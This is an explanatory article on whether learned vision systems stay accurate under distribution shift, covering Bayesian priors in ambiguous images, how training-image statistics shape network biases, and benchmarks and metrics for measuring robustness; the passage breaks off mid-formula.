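# Whether learned vision stays accurate when the statistics of scenes shift

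## What does it mean for the statistics of scenes to shift?

Computer vision is the field of computing that recovers facts about a scene from images of it, such as which objects it contains, how far away they are, and what shape their surfaces have. For decades researchers used hand-built methods, in which they wrote down the rules and assumptions and a computer carried them out. Most vision systems today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure fits these numbers to a large collection of example images.

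The images used to train a vision network are an uneven sample of possible scenes. Light mostly comes from above, cows mostly stand on grass, and people photograph chairs upright far more often than upside down. The scene statistics of a set of images are how often shapes, materials, lighting, viewpoints and surroundings occur in it, and how often they occur together. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training images and those of the images the network is later used on. The network's accuracy on images like the training images is its in-distribution accuracy, and its accuracy on images with different statistics is its out-of-distribution accuracy, which is usually lower. Part of the reason is that a single image leaves much about the scene undetermined, which is a problem for any vision system, not only neural networks.

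### One image fits many scenes

A camera loses information when it projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor. A small ball close by and a large ball far off can cover the same pixels. A grey patch can be dark paint in bright light or white paint in shade. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011) point out in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak* that infinitely many combinations of shape, surface colour and lighting fit any one image. The University of Toronto's web page *Shape from Shading* demonstrates this ambiguity with 3D-printed objects whose shapes were computed to exploit it. When each object is lit from a particular direction, its shading suggests a surface very different from its real one.

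Vision is usually considered an ill-posed problem, meaning one without a unique solution, so a viewer needs prior knowledge to pick the likeliest scene. *Information Is Where You Find It*, an article on theories of perception, questions this argument and treats perception as well posed in the environments where perceivers actually live. The two views are closer than they sound when the statistics of scenes shift, because if an image determines the scene only in a familiar environment, it may no longer do so when the environment changes.

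Either way, a system that outputs one interpretation has relied on something besides the pixels. It may be a structural assumption, a claim about how scenes or images come about that lets a method choose one interpretation among many (for instance, that there is a single light source). Or it may be a prior, the probability a system gives to an interpretation before it looks at the image. Bayes' rule states how a prior and an image combine. For a scene S and an image I,

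P(S|I) ∝ P(I|S) P(S)

The left side is the probability of the scene given the image. P(I|S), the likelihood, is the probability that this scene would produce this image, and P(S) is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the product by its sum over all candidate scenes gives actual probabilities, and *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017) includes this full form. To turn the probabilities into an answer, a system also needs a measure of how bad each kind of mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best answer is the most probable one.

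Optics and the camera determine the likelihood, so it is the same in Nairobi and Oslo if the camera and lens are the same, but the prior varies from place to place because it depends on which scenes are common.

### A bump or a dent

A grey disc on a grey background, bright at the top and darkening towards the bottom, can show either a bump or a dent, depending on where the light comes from. A bump's upper slope faces up, so it is bright when lit from above, while a dent's upper slope faces down, so it is bright when lit from below. People usually see bumps in such discs, and dents in discs that are bright at the bottom. In *Shape from Shading*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, Nayar attributes this to an assumption that light comes from above, which is sensible for a species that lives under the sun.

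Now some numbers. Suppose that bumps and dents are equally common in the training scenes, that light comes from above in 90% of them and from below in the rest, and that the direction of the light has nothing to do with the shape. Two kinds of scene produce a disc that is bright at the top:

- a bump under light from above, which makes up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all scenes
- a dent under light from below, which makes up 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of all scenes

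These two combinations always produce a bright-top disc, and the other two never do. Bright-top discs are therefore half of all images, and 0.45 / 0.50 = 90% of them show bumps. A system that outputs "bump" for every bright-top disc is right 90% of the time, and no system can do better from the disc alone.

Suppose the same system is used in a theatre with footlights, where light comes from above in only 30% of scenes. Bumps lit from above now make up 15% of all scenes, and dents lit from below make up 35%. Bright-top discs still make up half of all images, but only 15/50 = 30% of them are bumps, so the best answer is now "dent". Someone who compared the theatre images with the training images without knowing the true shapes would find no difference.

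That perfect disguise comes from the equal numbers of bumps and dents. In general, if a share b of the shapes are bumps and a share q of the scenes have light from above, bright-top discs make up bq + (1 − b)(1 − q) of the images, and the chance that one of them is a bump is bq divided by that total. A few cases:

| Bumps among the shapes | Scenes with light from above | Discs that are bright at the top | "Bump" is right for those discs |
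|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 97% |
| 80% | 30% | 38% | 63% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 50% |

When 80% of the shapes are bumps, the same change in lighting does show up in the images, where the share of discs with bright tops drops from 74% to 38%.

### Covariate shift and a change in P(answer|image)

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which probability changes. In a covariate shift, P(image) changes but P(answer|image) does not, so some images become more common and others rarer while the right answer to each stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In the world of discs, a covariate shift occurs if the light still comes from overhead in 90% of scenes but half the photographs are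 now taken at dusk, making their discs faint. A faint disc with a bright top is still a bump nine times in ten. An ideal system would lose no accuracy, but a real network may lose a great deal because it was trained on few faint discs.

The move to the theatre is a different kind of shift because it changes P(answer|image) itself, from 90% "bump" to 30%. Even a system that was ideal for the training scenes fails there, along with all the others.

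Researchers call a change in P(answer|image) concept shift, but they use the term for several different things. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance*, it means that the definition of a label changes as new knowledge arrives. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines concept shift by the change in probability but adds that computer-vision researchers often use the term interchangeably with a change in semantics, and it includes the arrival of new object categories as one case. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates the shift artificially by shuffling the class labels while the images stay fixed. None of these quite describes the theatre, where "bump" still means the same thing but what produces the image has changed. The phrase "a change in P(answer|image)" avoids the confusion.

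*Drift-to-Action Controllers* also shows how experimenters usually produce covariate shift in vision. They add blur or noise to an image, change its colours or style, or swap its background, and keep the label. The paper describes P(answer|image) as "approximately stable" under these changes. "Approximately" is fair, because with enough blur a cow's outline could equally be a horse's, and the best guess then depends on how many cows and horses there are.

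The distinction matters in practice because some kinds of shift are harder to correct than others. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks them by difficulty. When P(image) changes, or when the proportions of the answers change (label shift), engineers can often recover some of the lost accuracy by reweighting the training data or statistically aligning the training images with the new ones, because part of the process that generates the data has stayed the same. When P(answer|image) changes, neither ordinary transfer learning nor domain adaptation, the usual methods for carrying a model over to new data, can guarantee accuracy.

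The discs illustrate both cases and show that the categories overlap. In the last row of the table, the light is the same as in training but only 10% of the shapes are bumps, so this is a label shift. It also changes P(answer|image), because the image is ambiguous. The chance that a bright-top disc is a bump falls from 90% to 50%. An engineer could still correct for the shift without learning any of the true shapes. Under the training light, 90% of bumps and 10% of dents have a bright top, so if b is the share of bumps, the share of bright-top discs is 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b). The observed share is 18%, so b is 10%. This works because the link from shape to image is the same as in training. That link changed in the theatre, and the change can't be detected from the images. Reweighting multiplies each training image's influence by how much more common that image is in the new place, but every disc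 is as common as before, so every multiplier is 1. An engineer would need true shapes from the theatre or outside evidence about its lamps.

Images often contain evidence about where the light is, though. Suppose each image also includes a cast shadow that reveals the light's position. A bright-top disc with a shadow falling downwards can only be a bump, and Bayes' rule gives "bump" a probability of 1 whether overhead light is common or rare. Moving to the theatre then leaves P(answer|image) unchanged and only makes downward shadows rarer, which is a covariate shift. So having fewer lamps overhead can produce either kind of shift, depending on how much the image reveals about the light. Morgenstern and colleagues observe that most images do contain such information, including shadows that indicate oblique lighting, but a given system may not use it.

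### Assumptions that people write down

Hand-built methods have explicit assumptions. *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) is about stereo vision, which gets depth from disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the left eye's view and the right eye's. The hard part is deciding which point in one view matches which point in the other. With four identical dots in each view, there are sixteen possible pairings, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the physical world to rule out the other twelve. A point on a surface has only one position in space at any one time, so they assumed that each item in an image has at most one disparity (the uniqueness rule). Matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, so they assumed that disparity varies smoothly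 almost everywhere (the continuity rule).

Marr and Poggio's algorithm has a cell for every possible match. At each step, active neighbours at the same disparity excite a cell and active rivals along its two lines of sight inhibit it, so a state that breaks either rule is unstable. The algorithm found the correct matches in random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot patterns that look meaningless on their own but show shapes in depth when each eye views one.

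The uniqueness rule is safer than the continuity rule. Uniqueness almost always holds, since a speck of paint can't be in two places. Continuity depends more on the scene. It holds if depth edges take up only a small fraction of the image, so it would hold less well for a view through a hedge or a wire fence. Marr and Poggio point out an exception to uniqueness too. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, many points of the image receive light from both the fish and the glass, so one point of grey has two positions in depth. Their remedy was to match sharp changes in brightness, which usually belong to the fish, the bowl or a reflection alone.

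For motion, the classical assumption is that objects are rigid. Shimon Ullman's scheme in *The Interpretation of Structure from Motion* divides a moving image into groups of four elements, tests whether each group could be a rigid object, and combines the results. It rests on a theorem, restated in Longuet-Higgins's *A method of obtaining the relative positions of 4 points* (1991), that three views of four points fix the shape of the group and the relative orientations of the views. The points must be rigidly connected and not all in one plane, and the projection must be orthogonal, meaning that lines of sight are parallel, as they nearly are for a distant object. The theorem fixes the shape only up to a reflection in the image plane, which swaps near and far and so turns bumps into dents. Living bodies and cloth do not move rigidly, and Ullman's *Maximizing Rigidity* later addressed how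 to recover shape from "rubbery" motion as well.

Recovering shape from shading takes even more outside information, because the brightness of a point is one number, while the slope of the surface there has two components. *Shape From Shading* (Horn, 1970) related brightness to slope through a differential equation and solved it along curves that run across the object. The method requires knowing how the surface reflects light, where the light source is, and a starting point, including its distance and whether the surface is convex or concave there. Horn also assumed a uniform surface and warned that any unevenness in the material makes the method compute a wrong shape. He gives the example of facial make-up, which makes a slope look steeper by darkening it. Wrong assumptions about the light or the material can also make the solution inconsistent, and Horn suggested that a program might use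 these inconsistencies to correct its assumptions.

A reader of these papers can work out in advance where each method will fail when the scenes change. That is an advantage, but the methods need conditions that ordinary photographs seldom meet.

### Assumptions that training puts in

Nobody writes such rules into a neural network. Its designers choose a form for the function, collect images with correct answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the function's numbers until the average error over the training images is small. If f is the function and there are n images, the quantity to minimise is

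(1/n) × [error of f on image 1 + … + error of f on image n]

Only errors on training images enter this sum. Suppose the training set is 1,000 bright-top discs with visible shadows, and compare two functions that training might produce. One outputs "bump" whenever the top is bright. The other uses the shadow to work out where the light comes from, then works out the shape from the shading. If 100 of the discs were lit from below, the bright-top rule makes 100 errors and the shadow rule none, so training favours the shadow rule. If only one was lit from below, the difference in average error shrinks to one in a thousand. If the photographer always worked under a ceiling lamp, neither rule makes any errors, so the average error can't distinguish the rule based on optics from the one that relies on how the photographer lit the discs. In the theatre, the shadow rule would be right every time and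 the bright-top rule 30% of the time.

The case of the ceiling lamp is also a problem for the definitions. No training image was lit from below, so P(answer|image) has no training value for such an image, and one cannot say whether it changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general objection that where the training images and the new ones do not overlap, the usual measure of a change in P(answer|image) is ill-defined and cannot be estimated from data. The paper proposes a replacement that stays well defined, and an algorithm, DataShifts, that estimates both kinds of shift from samples.

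Using a trained network is justified only by the assumption that new images are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training images (abbreviated iid). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* argues that models fail catastrophically when new concepts appear because they rely on this assumption. The assumption is far broader than rigidity or smoothness because it covers every regularity in the training set, and no one has a list of those regularities.

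### The kinds of model

A trained network converts an image into a long series of internal numbers, called the learned representation, and bases its output on them. Networks differ in how they compute these numbers and in what their designers train them to do.

Convolutional networks stack many layers of small filters, each applied with the same weights at every position in the image. This design builds in a mild assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and let each patch use information from every other patch, so more of what they learn depends on the training images. Researchers often train both kinds on photographs with category labels, such as "cow" or "teapot".

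Labeling images is expensive, and two newer kinds of training don't need labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions from the internet. Its training pulls the representation of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A user can then classify a picture by comparing it with any set of written descriptions. Self-supervised models learn from images alone. In the DINO family, which includes Meta's recent DINOv3, one copy of a network learns to reproduce what another copy computes from a different crop of the same picture. CLIP and DINOv3 are both vision foundation models, large networks that people train once on very many images and reuse for many tasks.

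Depth networks take one image and output a distance for every pixel, something geometry alone can't determine. 3D reconstruction networks take several images of a scene and output its shape and often the camera positions. Competing hand-built methods rely on epipolar geometry, which describes how the positions of two cameras limit where a point can appear in both images.

Vision-language models join an image network to a language model, take pictures and text as input, and answer in text. Their priors come from both parts, since the language model has already learned from text that dogs have four legs before it receives any pictures.

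## How do regularities in training images get into a network?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on simple properties, such as the tilt of an edge or the colour of a patch. Researchers can count how often each tilt occurs in a set of photographs, then change those frequencies. For example, they can rotate every photograph by 45 degrees so that diagonal edges become the most common, train a new network on the rotated photographs, and compare it with one trained on the originals.

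Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, and people are better at noticing a small change in tilt when a line is nearly horizontal or vertical. Vision scientists call this the oblique effect, and they have also found it in cats, octopuses and goldfish. The usual explanation is efficient coding, the idea that a brain with limited capacity devotes more of it to whatever occurs most often. It is hard to tell how much of the effect in animals comes from experience and how much from evolution or anatomy. This is easier to study in artificial networks, because the experimenter chooses every training image.

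### Sensitivity to tilt and colour

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, looked for the oblique effect inside networks. They needed a measure of how strongly a layer of a network responds to a small change in the stimulus. If y1 to yN are the outputs of the layer's N units and θ is the angle of a striped pattern, their sensitivity measure is

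D(θ) = (∂y1/∂θ)² + … + (∂yN/∂θ)²

Each term is the squared rate at which one unit's output changes as the pattern rotates. The patterns were Gabor patches, stripes that fade out towards the edges, and the measure averages over ten positions of the stripes.

Two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet18) and a vision transformer were trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. All three were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical orientations, and this pattern was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with their initial random weights did not show it. Shuffling a trained network's weights within each block, which keeps their sizes but scrambles their arrangement, removed it.

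Benjamin and colleagues then retrained some of the networks on ImageNet with every image turned by 45 degrees. (They left out the transformer because of the expense.) The retrained networks were less sensitive at horizontal and vertical and more sensitive at the diagonals, but some of the extra sensitivity at horizontal and vertical remained. One cause was pooling, a step in the architecture that summarises neighbouring values on a square grid. When the pooling windows overlap, as they do in the older network AlexNet, the grid itself makes a network more sensitive to horizontal and vertical.

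Colour is a cleaner test because a square grid should not favour red over green. The team showed ResNet18 plain coloured images and varied their hue (position on the colour wheel). The network's sensitivity was higher at hues that were more common among ImageNet's strongly coloured pixels. Training on a copy of ImageNet with all hues shifted by 90 degrees shifted the sensitivity peaks to match. The figures for these experiments each show a single trained network, because training many on ImageNet takes a lot of computation. They therefore don't show how much the pattern varies between training runs.

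Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, had already dealt with that problem for orientation. They trained twelve VGG-16 networks, four on upright ImageNet images, four on the images rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on the images rotated by 45 degrees. They skipped the usual random left-right flips, which would have altered the mix of orientations, and covered each photograph with a soft-edged circular mask so that its straight borders would not count as edges.

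The researchers measured Fisher information, which divides the squared slope of a unit's response to orientation by the variance of its responses to different images with the same orientation. This measures how well a layer can tell two nearby angles apart despite other differences between the images. The test images were photographs filtered to keep only a narrow range of orientations, which shifted in one-degree steps across the set.

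In each group, the peaks lay near the orientations most common in training, and the units tuned to those orientations were more numerous and more sharply tuned. Untrained networks had nearly flat curves. Their deepest layers had a weak preference for horizontal and vertical, less than a fifth as strong as the trained network's, which fits with the finding that architecture contributes something. When the training images were rotated, the curves kept their shape and moved with the images, whereas Benjamin and colleagues found only a partial shift. The circular mask may partly explain the difference.

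A network's Fisher information for orientation only approximately matches how often each angle appears in training. If the network used its capacity to represent orientation optimally, its Fisher information would be highest exactly at the most common angles. In the deep layers, it peaked about five degrees to either side of those angles and dipped in between. Henderson and Serences suggest that a network trained to name objects benefits more from detecting that an edge is vertical than from measuring how far it is from vertical.

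Rotating photographs changes the direction of the light as well as the orientation of the edges, which makes rotated ImageNet useful for testing assumptions about lighting. It can also leave traces of processing, because JPEG files store a picture in small square blocks and turning the picture turns the faint grid between them. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) found that networks trained to estimate a photograph's rotation relied on this grid. In one test, two such networks followed the grid on 97% of images but still chose the correct quadrant on about 90%, so they used the content for the rough angle and the grid for the fine angle. This matters less when the task is to name objects, because a grid turned by the same amount in every image doesn't help to distinguish a teapot from a cow.

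### Why common patterns come first

Efficient coding attributes uneven sensitivity to limited capacity, but that explanation fits these networks badly because they have more units than the images have pixels and no internal noise when in use. Benjamin and colleagues propose that uneven sensitivity comes from the order in which a network learns, and demonstrate this in a network simple enough to solve analytically.

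The network multiplies a small grey image patch by a matrix of weights and must output the same patch. Copying every pixel would do this perfectly and make the network equally sensitive to everything, so any unevenness in its sensitivity must come from training.

A patch is a sum of fixed patterns called principal components, chosen so that their amounts are uncorrelated across the training patches. In natural images, broad changes from light to dark vary most from patch to patch and fine detail varies least. Take one component, and let x be the amount of it in a patch, measured from the average. Let v be the variance of x over the training patches, and let w be the network's weight on this component, so that the network outputs wx. The average squared error is then v(1 − w)². Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes w in the direction that reduces the error, at a speed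 proportional to the slope, 2v(1 − w). With the factor of 2 absorbed into the unit of time,

dw/dt = v(1 − w)

and a weight that starts from zero follows

w(t) = 1 − exp(−vt)

Every weight ends at 1, but the weights on high-variance components get there sooner. The output's sensitivity to a component is w². For two components with variances of 4 and 1:

| Training time t | Weight, v = 4 | Weight, v = 1 | Sensitivity, v = 4 | Sensitivity, v = 1 |
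|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If training stops at t = 0.5, the network is nearly five times as sensitive to the high-variance component. By t = 5, the difference has almost disappeared.

The paper's text describes v as the standard deviation of the component, but its equations take v from the covariance matrix of the images, so it is the variance. A component with twice the standard deviation therefore grows four times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

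Adding layers makes the order in which the network learns the components more distinct. With two layers the equation becomes dw/dt = 2vw(1 − w), where w is now the combined weight of both layers. A small weight therefore grows slowly at first and then quickly. If both components start at 0.01, the weights at t = 1 are 0.97 and 0.07, whereas a single layer starting from zero would have reached 0.98 and 0.63 by the same time. These equations are exact if the weights start aligned with the components, and approximately right if the starting weights are small.

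A feature's variance is close to its frequency only when the feature is rare. If a feature is present in a share p of the images and absent from the rest, its variance is p(1 − p). A feature found in 99% of the images therefore has the same variance as one found in 1%, and a feature found in all of them has none. In this model, a network gains no sensitivity to the direction of light if that direction is the same in every training image.

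Most vision networks have to give an answer, not copy their input. In that case the weight also depends on c, the covariance between the feature and the correct answer:

w(t) = (c/v)(1 − exp(−vt))

The weight now approaches c/v instead of 1. If two features have the same final weight, the one with more variance reaches it sooner. A feature unrelated to the answers has c = 0 and gains no weight, however common it is.

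Common orientations also tend to be more useful for learning a task, because they supply more labelled examples. Benjamin and colleagues designed an experiment to separate frequency from usefulness. They trained a three-layer nonlinear network to sort striped patterns into 60 bins of three degrees each. In the uneven version of the data, the most common orientation appeared three times as often as the rarest. They then randomly deleted labels, removing more for the common orientations, until the data held equal information about every bin. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

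That result makes it harder to dismiss the explanation as a peculiarity of linear networks. However, the authors concede that nonlinearity makes the decomposition into components inaccurate, so they cannot say exactly which features a real network learns first. Their account also implies that the unevenness should shrink with longer training, as it does in the table. Henderson and Serences saw something similar in their upright networks, where the overall bias was already strong at 50,000 training steps, peaked at around 100,000 and had declined, but not disappeared, by 400,000.

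### Biases that come from a different regularity

A network's bias may come from statistics other than those the bias most resembles. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a small network called MotionNet to identify the direction and speed of moving images. Each input was six frames of a 32-by-32-pixel patch sliding across a photograph in one of eight directions and at one of eight speeds. Rideaux and Welchman made 1,000 sequences for each combination and trained the network on a random 70% of all the sequences, so all directions were about equally common. MotionNet identified the right combination for about 80% of new sequences, against 1.56% by chance.

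Even so, more of its first-layer units responded best to motion along the horizontal and vertical axes than along the diagonals. Rideaux and Welchman suspected the edges in the photographs, and trained further networks to find out, ten for each kind of image:

- With the same photographs rotated by 45 degrees, most units preferred diagonal motion.
- With random round dots, which have no orientation, the preferences were uniform.
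- With dots stretched along the horizontal and vertical axes, or along the diagonals, the matching bias came back.

The bias in motion therefore came from the orientation of edges in still images.

MotionNet's judgements of speed also had an indirect cause. People see low-contrast patterns as moving more slowly than they really are. The standard explanation is that the brain has a prior for slow speeds, because most things in the world are still or slow, and relies on it more when the evidence is poor. MotionNet made the same mistake although all speeds were equally common in its training. Rideaux and Welchman traced the mistake to a link between speed and contrast. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar, so a slow-moving patch changes little and has low contrast over time, while a fast one crosses more varied parts of the scene.

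MotionNet stored the link between low contrast and slow speed in its offsets, which are constants added to each unit's output. The offsets favoured slow speeds, and they had more influence on its speed estimates when lower contrast weakened the signal from the image. When the researchers reversed the link by raising the contrast of slow training sequences and lowering that of fast ones, the new networks judged low-contrast patterns to be moving faster. Training on twice as many slow sequences as fast ones, or the reverse, did not remove the bias towards slow speeds. Someone who looked only at MotionNet's errors could reasonably have concluded that it had learned a prior for slow speeds.

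In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, a network was more confident when signal and noise were both strong than when both were weak, although it was equally accurate in both cases. Training with a fixed ratio of signal to noise removed this bias, and training with a fixed signal and varying noise reversed it.

In Bayesian terms, biases like these act as a prior when the image is unclear. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports a network whose estimates of orientation, like people's, shifted towards horizontal and vertical when the evidence was weak and away from them when it was strong. Nobody had given the network a prior, but its Fisher information matched the distribution of orientations in its training data.

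### Biases without a control

*Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases* (Bahador, 2025), a preprint, is less convincing than the experiments above because, unlike them, it did not involve changing the training images. Bahador took a vision transformer already trained on ordinary images and adapted it to report the properties of lines on a black background, using four sets of 50,000 synthetic images. Errors in the reported angle were smallest for lines at 180 degrees (horizontal), whatever their length, width or colour. Bahador calls this an oblique effect and attributes it mainly to the transformer's earlier training and its architecture.

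An oblique effect should also produce small errors at 0, 90 and 270 degrees. The advantage at 180 degrees alone may come from how the experiment encodes angles, with 0 degrees at −1, 180 degrees at 0 and angles just below 360 degrees near +1. If a network can't determine the angle and outputs a value near the middle of this range, its errors will be smallest for lines at 180 degrees. The images can be ambiguous in this way, because a plain line drawn at 10 degrees looks the same as one drawn at 190 degrees unless its position shows which end came first. In the simplest set, a quarter of the errors were larger than 60 degrees.

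The evidence on colour is also thin. Angle errors averaged 38 degrees for blue lines and 27 for orange ones, but the medians were about 7 and 5, so most of the gap comes from a minority of very large errors. The preprint does not compare the errors with how often each colour occurs in the earlier training images, or with the errors of an untrained network. Benjamin and colleagues did compare their transformer with an untrained copy, so their work is better evidence that transformers acquire a preference for horizontal and vertical orientations.

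Researchers often face the same difficulty with commercial models, which they cannot retrain. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested such models on the eye-chart letter E, turned in different directions. They were highly accurate when the E faced right, and their wrong answers mostly named a single direction. The paper attributes this to training on mostly upright images. That is plausible, but an E facing right is also the normal letter, so the cause could be upright text in the training images more than anything about scenes.

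### Sensitivity is not accuracy

Benjamin and colleagues measured how much a layer's response changes as a stripe turns or a colour shifts. None of this shows that a network names objects less accurately when the statistics change, because a large change inside the network may make no difference to its answer. A good classifier should give the same answer despite many such changes, since a mug is still a mug when its handle tilts by two degrees.

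Henderson and Serences measured accuracy on objects only to monitor training. The correct category was among their networks' top five guesses about 60% of the time, which they describe as relatively low and attribute partly to leaving out the usual random flips and rescaling. They always tested the networks on photographs rotated by the same amount as the training photographs, so their results don't show how a network trained on upright images would have done on tilted ones.

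MotionNet was about 50% accurate on sequences from a film of a car driving through a busy town, well above chance but far below its 80% on sliding photographs. The film sequences differed from the training set in several ways, including the kind of motion, so the drop can't be attributed to any one regularity.

There is also evidence that a large change in simple image statistics can have little effect on how a network classifies objects. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) trained control networks on versions of ImageNet reduced to grey outlines. This had little or no effect on their shape bias, the tendency to classify an object by its shape rather than its texture when the two conflict. Networks trained on images broken up into short line segments or dots did become more shape-biased.

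## How is accuracy under a shift measured?

To measure accuracy under a shift, researchers must choose images that represent the new conditions and a way to compare the scores. Either choice can change the conclusion, and sometimes reverse it. Most established tests concern object recognition and start from ImageNet, because researchers have trained so many networks on it.

### Five ways to build a test

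The mildest test uses new images collected by the same procedure as the original test set. ImageNetV2, made in 2019, is such a set for ImageNet, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 78 ordinary ImageNet networks on it, and every one was less accurate than on the original test set. People are about equally accurate on both, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise. The shift comes from small, unplanned differences in how the two teams gathered photographs, which makes it realistic but hard to trace to any particular statistical regularity.

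Other researchers collect natural images chosen to differ from ImageNet's. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The shift is large and its general nature is known, but a sketch differs from a photograph in colour, texture, shading and background at once, so a network's failure on sketches of teapots doesn't show which of these features it needed.

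To build ImageNet-A, a natural variant of ImageNet, researchers downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites and kept only those that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% for 200 categories). Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects how much a network resembles the particular ResNet-50 used to select the photographs.

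Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C by corrupting ImageNet's own test photographs with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The object, its pose and its surroundings stay the same, so the tester knows what changed. However, these corruptions mostly change the quality of the image, not the scene.

A tester can change one thing about the scene itself by building the scene in software. Meta's PUG (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics) datasets come from a video-game engine, in which researchers place a 3D object and vary one factor, such as its pose, its background or the lighting. This gives the clearest link between a change and an error. But a rendered chair doesn't look quite like a photographed one, so a network may fail because of the rendering rather than the change being tested. One remedy is to train on renders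 too, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) did in *Accuracy on the Line* for networks that estimate an object's pose. They then tested on renders with altered lighting and textures.

The last approach is to edit one thing in a real photograph, for example by replacing the meadow behind a cow with a beach. The tester then compares the network's answers to the original and the edited copy, which is called a counterfactual image. The edit can leave traces, and networks can pick up very faint ones, like the JPEG grid that helped some of them estimate how far a photograph had been turned. A careful tester therefore also makes an edit that shouldn't matter, such as moving the cow to a different meadow with the same tool.

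### Comparing the scores

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The first has the smaller drop, but the second is more accurate on the shifted images, so someone who only has to deal with those images would choose it.

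Mean corruption error, the usual score for ImageNet-C, compares a model with a reference model. For a corruption c, let E(c, s) be the model's error rate at strength s. Then

CE(c) = [E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5)] / [Eref(c, 1) + … + Eref(c, 5)]

where Eref is the error rate of the reference (AlexNet, for ImageNet-C). The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over all corruptions, usually as a percentage, and lower is better.

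A model can get a good score this way without being especially robust, because a model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images tends to make fewer on corrupted ones. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, report mean corruption errors for nine vision-language models that answered multiple-choice questions about altered pictures, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. Here are six of them, next to a much simpler number, each model's error rate on the unaltered pictures divided by Gemma's:

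| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Errors on unaltered pictures, relative to Gemma | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 63% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 67% | 70.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 74% | 81.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 79% | 78.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 91% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns differ by at most about seven points. Most of what the mean corruption error measures here also shows up on uncorrupted images.

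A model can also have high average accuracy but fail on every image in some group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A system that assumes overhead light for every grey disc is right 90% of the time in the training scenes, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it is wrong about every disc lit from below. If only the proportions of the groups change, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each image belongs to. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, the groups were regions of the world. Models trained on satellite photographs taken between 2002 and 2013 were scored by their accuracy on photographs from 2016 to 2018 in the region where they did worst.

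Error consistency measures whether two observers, such as a person and a network, make mistakes on the same images. If they are right on shares a and b of the images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of them. If the observed share is po, error consistency is

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

κ is 1 when a person and a network make mistakes on the same images and 0 when their mistakes overlap no more than chance would produce. If the person is right on 80% of images and the network on 90%, the agreement expected by chance, pe, is 0.74. If they are both right or both wrong on 80% of images, κ is only (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

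### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They plotted the out-of-distribution accuracy of many ordinary networks against their in-distribution accuracy and fitted a line. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

where β is the value that the line predicts. Suppose two networks both have an in-distribution accuracy of 75%, and the line predicts 60% for networks at that level. One of them gets 60% on the shifted images, so its effective robustness is zero. The other gets 68%, so its effective robustness is 8 points.

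The line is straight only after a change of scale, because accuracy can't go above 100%. Taori and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

ln[β / (1 − β)] = w ln[x / (1 − x)] + b

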